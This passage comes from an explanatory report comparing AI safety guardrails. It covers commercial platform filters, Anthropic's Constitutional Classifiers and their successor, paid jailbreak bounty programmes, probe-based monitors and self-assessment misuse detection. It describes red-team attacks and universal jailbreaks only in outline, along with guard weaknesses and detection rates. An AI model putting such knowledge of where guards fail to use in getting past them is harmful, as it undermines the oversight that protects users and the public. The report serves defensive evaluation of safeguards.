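The filter removed two thirds of Mistral's harmful errors and 40% of Llama's, but only one from each of the two OpenAI models. The OpenAI models are stronger and had fewer harmful errors to remove, but the filter also caught a smaller share of them, 2 of 19 compared with 34 of 63 for Mistral and Llama. That difference is too large to attribute to chance.

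The errors that remain in a good model's answers are probably harder for another model to detect. Many of the harmful errors in the study were omissions, such as failing to mention that the patient needs somebody to drive them home, and an answer like that contains nothing false. The study did not compare the types of error the filter caught with those it missed, so this is only a likely explanation.

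The results also make the filter look better than it was, because when DeepSeek-R1 wrongly rejected a correct answer, the referral that replaced it counted as free of errors. Kaumenova and colleagues acknowledge the problem and warn that patients would gain little from an assistant that often sends them back to the clinic with questions the instructions already answer.

Their other figures allow an estimate of how often this happened. Experts had marked 252 answers. DeepSeek-R1 found 58% of the errors, and 56% of the answers it rejected were wrong. Combined with its overall accuracy of 86%, these figures imply that it caught 23 errors, missed 17 and rejected 18 correct answers.

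The balance was much worse for o3. DeepSeek-R1 rejected about 9% of o3's answers in the full set of conversations. At that rate, it would have rejected about 21 of the 231 in the table, and only three of those 21 contained an error. The filter would therefore have sent patients to the clinic unnecessarily about 18 times to remove one harmful answer.

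## Guards in commercial services: Unit 42's platform test and Anthropic's classifiers

Many operators don't install their own guard because they rent a model from a cloud platform with built-in filters. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the filters of three large platforms, using tests completed before 10 March 2025. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, a security company that advertises its own AI protection products in the same article, so it has an interest in showing that built-in filters leave gaps. Unit 42 withheld the platforms' names, so nobody can repeat the comparison or use it to choose a supplier.

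### Three platforms on the same prompts

The test had 1,123 prompts. The 123 malicious ones came from JailbreakBench, and human reviewers had previously confirmed that each could draw out a harmful answer. The 1,000 harmless ones included factual questions, maths problems and requests to review computer code. Unit 42 switched on every safety filter at its strictest setting and used the same target model on all three platforms. These are the results for the input filters:

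| Platform | Malicious prompts blocked (of 123) | Malicious prompts missed | Harmless prompts blocked (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 (52.8%) | 58 | 1 (0.1%) |
| 2 | 112 (91.1%) | 11 | 6 (0.6%) |
| 3 | 114 (92.7%) | 9 | 131 (13.1%) |

(Unit 42's breakdown of Platform 1's misses covers only 51 prompts and does not explain the other seven.)

An operator who counted only missed prompts would choose Platform 3. It missed two fewer than Platform 2, a difference that could easily be chance, but it blocked 125 more harmless prompts. Of its 131 false alarms, 95 were maths questions and 25 were code reviews, so it would be a poor choice for a homework service. A milder setting might fix this, but Unit 42 tested only the strictest.

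Platform 2 looks like the best choice for most operators. Platform 1 might suit a coding assistant whose target model already refuses reliably, because it raised one false alarm while Platform 2 raised six, all on code reviews. That difference could be due to chance.

### What the target model refused anyway

With the input filters off, the target model refused 109 of the 123 malicious prompts by itself, leaving 14 that needed a guard. When Unit 42 turned on the input filters alone, five harmful answers remained on Platform 1 and none on the other two. Platform 3's two extra blocks therefore prevented no additional harmful answers, and only five of Platform 1's 58 misses led to one.

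Unit 42 also tested the output filters alone. Of the 14 harmful answers, Platform 1's filter caught nine, Platform 2's caught 13 and Platform 3's caught eight. Platform 3 had the strictest input filter, but its output filter missed the most harmful answers. The numbers are too small to be sure that its output filter is worse, but an operator who compared only the input filters would not have noticed the possible weakness.

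### Delay and over-refusal in other services

*No Free Lunch with Guardrails* tested and timed named services. Its researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the services tested. The table shows F1 scores on two sets of harmless prompts and two sets of adversarial ones. PHTest contains harmless prompts that look harmful, and Awesome ChatGPT Prompts is a public collection of ready-made instructions for chat models.

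| Guard | PHTest (harmless) | Awesome ChatGPT Prompts (harmless) | SAGE (adversarial) | Advanced jailbreaks (adversarial) | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure Content Safety | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.010 | 0.077 | 0.07 s |
| Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails | 0.938 | 0.112 | 0.922 | 0.994 | 0.20 s |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.896 | 0.998 | 0.835 | 0.706 | 0.26–0.28 s |
| Enkrypt AI's service | 0.920 | 0.993 | 0.904 | 0.986 | 0.05 s |
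| GPT-4o, short instruction | 0.975 | 0.995 | 0.940 | 0.903 | 1.0 s |
| GPT-4o, told to reason first | 0.956 | 0.988 | 0.964 | 0.949 | 4.3–4.8 s |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, told to reason first | 0.857 | 0.972 | 0.986 | 0.988 | 7.9–8.6 s |

Azure and Bedrock made opposite errors. If a set contains only one kind of prompt, harmful or harmless, the share that a guard handles correctly is F1 / (2 − F1). On that assumption, Azure caught about 0.5% of the harmful SAGE prompts, while Bedrock passed only about 6% of the harmless ready-made prompts. An operator who counted only misses would rank Bedrock far ahead of Azure, and might then find that Bedrock rejected nearly every prompt of one common type. But Bedrock's F1 was at least 0.938 on three of the other four harmless sets.

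The chat models were good at catching attacks but slow. Telling GPT-4o to reason before giving its verdict improved its score on both adversarial sets in the table, but lowered it slightly on both harmless sets and more than quadrupled the delay. A user might accept a four-second wait for a long report, but not before every reply in a conversation.

### A guard trained from written rules

Anthropic has published much more about its guards than the platforms in Unit 42's test have about theirs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes guards with the narrow purpose of stopping Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The team's main concern was the universal jailbreak, a method that draws detailed harmful answers to most or all questions in a field. Someone without expertise would need many such answers to complete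 a complicated process.

The team trained the guards from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content in plain language. Buying restricted chemicals is on the forbidden side, for example, and school chemistry is on the permitted side. The list becomes training data in four steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes prompts for every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
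2. Another model removes any refusals that have slipped in.
3. Software translates and rewords the examples, and recasts some in the style of known attacks.
4. The team adds ordinary harmless prompts from contractors and trains the guards on the whole collection.

If a new danger appears, the team can change the list and generate new data without waiting for people to label examples. The permitted categories matter as much as the forbidden ones. Without the data generated from the permitted categories, the guards caught far fewer attacks at the same false-alarm rate.

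The 2025 system has an input filter and an output filter. The output filter does not hold the answer back until it is complete. After each token *t*, it estimates the probability *s* that the whole answer will turn out to be harmful, and the service stops the answer as soon as one estimate exceeds the threshold. The effective score is therefore the highest so far:

*p*ₜ = max(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₜ)

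An output filter may stop an answer only after the user has read something harmful. Sharma and colleagues checked about 10,000 answers to adversarial prompts for this and found that the filter stopped 117 of them (1.17%) too late.

### The best starting point was not the safest chat model

In an experiment directly relevant to the selection rule, the team trained the same guards from three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku: the raw model before any training as an assistant, one trained to be helpful and harmless, and one trained only to be helpful. The raw model produced the best input and output filters.

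A count of unethical answers would almost certainly favour the harmless version, because its training teaches it to refuse. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this training handicaps a guard, because a model that has learned to treat every discussion of explosives as harmful has to unlearn that before it can apply a narrower rule about chemical weapons. The helpful-only version also did worse than the raw model, so any earlier training that conflicts with the guard's task may cause the problem, not just safety training. The experiment tested models that were trained further as guards, so its results might not apply to chat models used as they are.

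### Paying people to break the prototype

Anthropic paid people to attack a prototype because a fixed set of prompts cannot test what happens when an attacker sees a refusal and tries something else. It used HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, and invited 405 people, of whom 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a method that got the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions. The testers knew how the system was built and learned which of their answers had passed, more help than a real attacker would get.

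Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent about 4,700 hours on the task, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400. An answer passed if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, although nine passed on more than six. When the team required full detail, the most successful tester answered six questions across all their reports.

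The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so no company could have sold it, even though it was a success when judged only by harmful answers.

The team later replayed a sample of the testers' prompts against different set-ups. A version of Claude without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16%, and the normal version to about 14%. Adding the input filter cut the rate to 2%, and adding both filters cut it to 0.5%. Safety training therefore made little difference to these prompts, while the guards stopped almost all the remaining attacks. The testers had written the prompts to get past the guards, often by changing what the question asked, which probably explains why even the unprotected model's rate was so low.

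### A version fit for real traffic

For the next version, the team built the guards from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, expanded the list of permitted content and reset the thresholds. It chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false alarms below fixed limits on two public collections of prompts. This approach is close to the opposite of the selection rule, since a guard with too many false alarms is rejected before anyone compares misses.

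| Measure | Test set | Without guards | With guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | Generated adversarial prompts about chemical weapons | 86% | 4.4% |
| Increase in refusals | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | – | 0.38 percentage points |
| Increase in computing cost | Estimate from Claude.ai traffic | – | 23.7% |

Anthropic's public summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the number of adversarial prompts as 10,000. The paper reports the result for 5,681 held-out attacks, which are of kinds absent from the training data. The team discarded prompts that failed against a model without safety training, so the 86% is not a typical harmful-answer rate either.

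The extra refusals amount to about 19 conversations in 5,000, which could be due to chance. But the false-alarm rate was 26% on graduate-level chemistry questions, compared with 1.5% on easier ones. In 1,000 chemistry conversations with ordinary users, the guards blocked 3.4% in addition to the 3.6% that Claude itself refused, so a chemistry department would be blocked much more often than the average customer.

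The team also compared its trained guards with a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructed in three different ways to act as a guard. The trained guards caught more attacks than Sonnet did with any of the three sets of instructions, added fewer refusals and cost less to run.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a public demonstration in which outsiders could test a guarded model with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, the source of all the figures here, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a method that Anthropic accepted as universal. The company paid the four $55,000 in total.

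The result shows that "no universal jailbreak found" describes only the attempts made so far. The finding also depends on how a universal jailbreak is defined. Under the rule for the first test, a method that got answers to nine questions out of ten would not have counted. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, objected that a method that worked on only some of the questions would still show worrying gaps.

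### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) partly meet this objection in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They count "high-risk vulnerabilities", which are methods that get a model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. They also divide this count by the number of queries testers sent, because a system that faces more attempts will usually show more failures.

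Further testing had shown weaknesses in judging prompts and answers separately. Some of the attacks also made the target model less capable. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%, so a simple count of unethical answers may overstate how useful those answers are.

The paper compares four systems:

- The last-generation system has separate input and output filters.
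- The exchange classifier reads the answer together with its prompt while the target model is writing.
- The two-stage cascade checks everything with a small classifier and sends the roughly 10% that it flags to a larger one.
- The production system replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the target model's own activations.

| System | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost (last generation = 100) |
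|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fall in cost is the clearest improvement. The probe is almost free because the target model has already computed the activations, and only about 5.5% of traffic goes on to the second classifier. For that traffic, the final score combines the two:

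*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

The evidence on robustness is weaker than the ranking suggests. If the newest and oldest systems were equally robust, there would still be about a 15% chance that the newest had at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities found in the two. The tests also differed in which Claude models the systems protected, and for the last two tests Anthropic replaced half the questions and changed the rewards, raising the top prize to $35,000.

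Cunningham and colleagues compare the production system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their own rebuilt version of the old system had a rate of only 0.073%. Refusals did not fall at every step, since the exchange classifier and the cascade both refused less than the production system. These rates count every block on real traffic, including correct ones, so the false-alarm rates must be lower. But harmful requests are rare, so most of the blocks could still be mistakes.

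Paid testers found no universal jailbreak for the production system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Paid testing found none for the cascade either, but according to a footnote, expert testers outside the bounty programme did find some, with considerable effort and automated tools. Bounty testing can therefore miss what other experts find, although the paper doesn't report that this happened with the production system.

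In separate tests on about 7,000 saved attack attempts, the probe and a classifier together did better than either alone. Karne's pairs of guards showed no such benefit, perhaps because he blocked whatever either guard flagged, whereas Cunningham and colleagues used a weighted average of the scores. They also chose the weights on the same data they used to measure the result, though equal weights worked almost as well.

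Like Jev, a probe writes no text, so the selection rule could not have ranked it.

### What happens to a flagged request

When a request triggers a guard, Anthropic's more recent models sometimes pass it to another model instead of refusing. On Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, requests that trigger a biology guard go to Opus 5, which has less knowledge of dangerous biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Opus 5 can give a malicious user less help. The system card, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, describes a similar fallback to an Opus model for some requests about developing advanced language models.

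The fallback makes a false alarm less harmful, since the user may still get an answer, though a weaker one. A company can therefore set a stricter threshold, and Anthropic seems to have done so. According to *Anthropic says these topics are too dangerous to let its Fable 5* (2026), a press report, the company put false alarms at under 5% of sessions in testing and admitted that the guards were stricter than it would like. That ceiling is 100 times the production system's refusal rate of 0.05%, although the first figure is per session and the second per query, and Fable 5's guards cover more subjects. Anthropic also said that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

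A guard's strictness also depends on the target model. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the model has lighter cybersecurity safeguards than Mythos 5 because it is much less capable in that field. Some rules also depend on the user. NeuralTrust, an AI security vendor, reports that Opus 5 will look for weaknesses in source code for anyone, but not in compiled programs, and that vetted security professionals can have blocks lifted. NeuralTrust describes the guard as a probe that checks all traffic and a trained classifier that checks what the probe flags, the same design as in the 2026 paper.

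Since June 2026, Anthropic has also used Claude to monitor its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the service adds a short instruction after each answer, and the model reports whether the request may have been harmful, what kind of harm it involved and how urgently a person should look at it. The check takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

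On Fable 5, this self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the most urgent ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The first two figures cover only conversations that the stronger classifier flagged, so harmful conversations it missed do not count against the self-assessment. Zhang and colleagues report that the monitor has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had not found.

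Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that self-assessment flags lead to a later review and that Anthropic may keep the flagged conversations for investigation. Because self-assessment does not block anything, no user loses an answer to a false alarm, which makes a 1% false-alarm rate easier to accept. An input filter with the same rate would refuse one harmless request in 100, about 20 times as many as the production system blocked in total.
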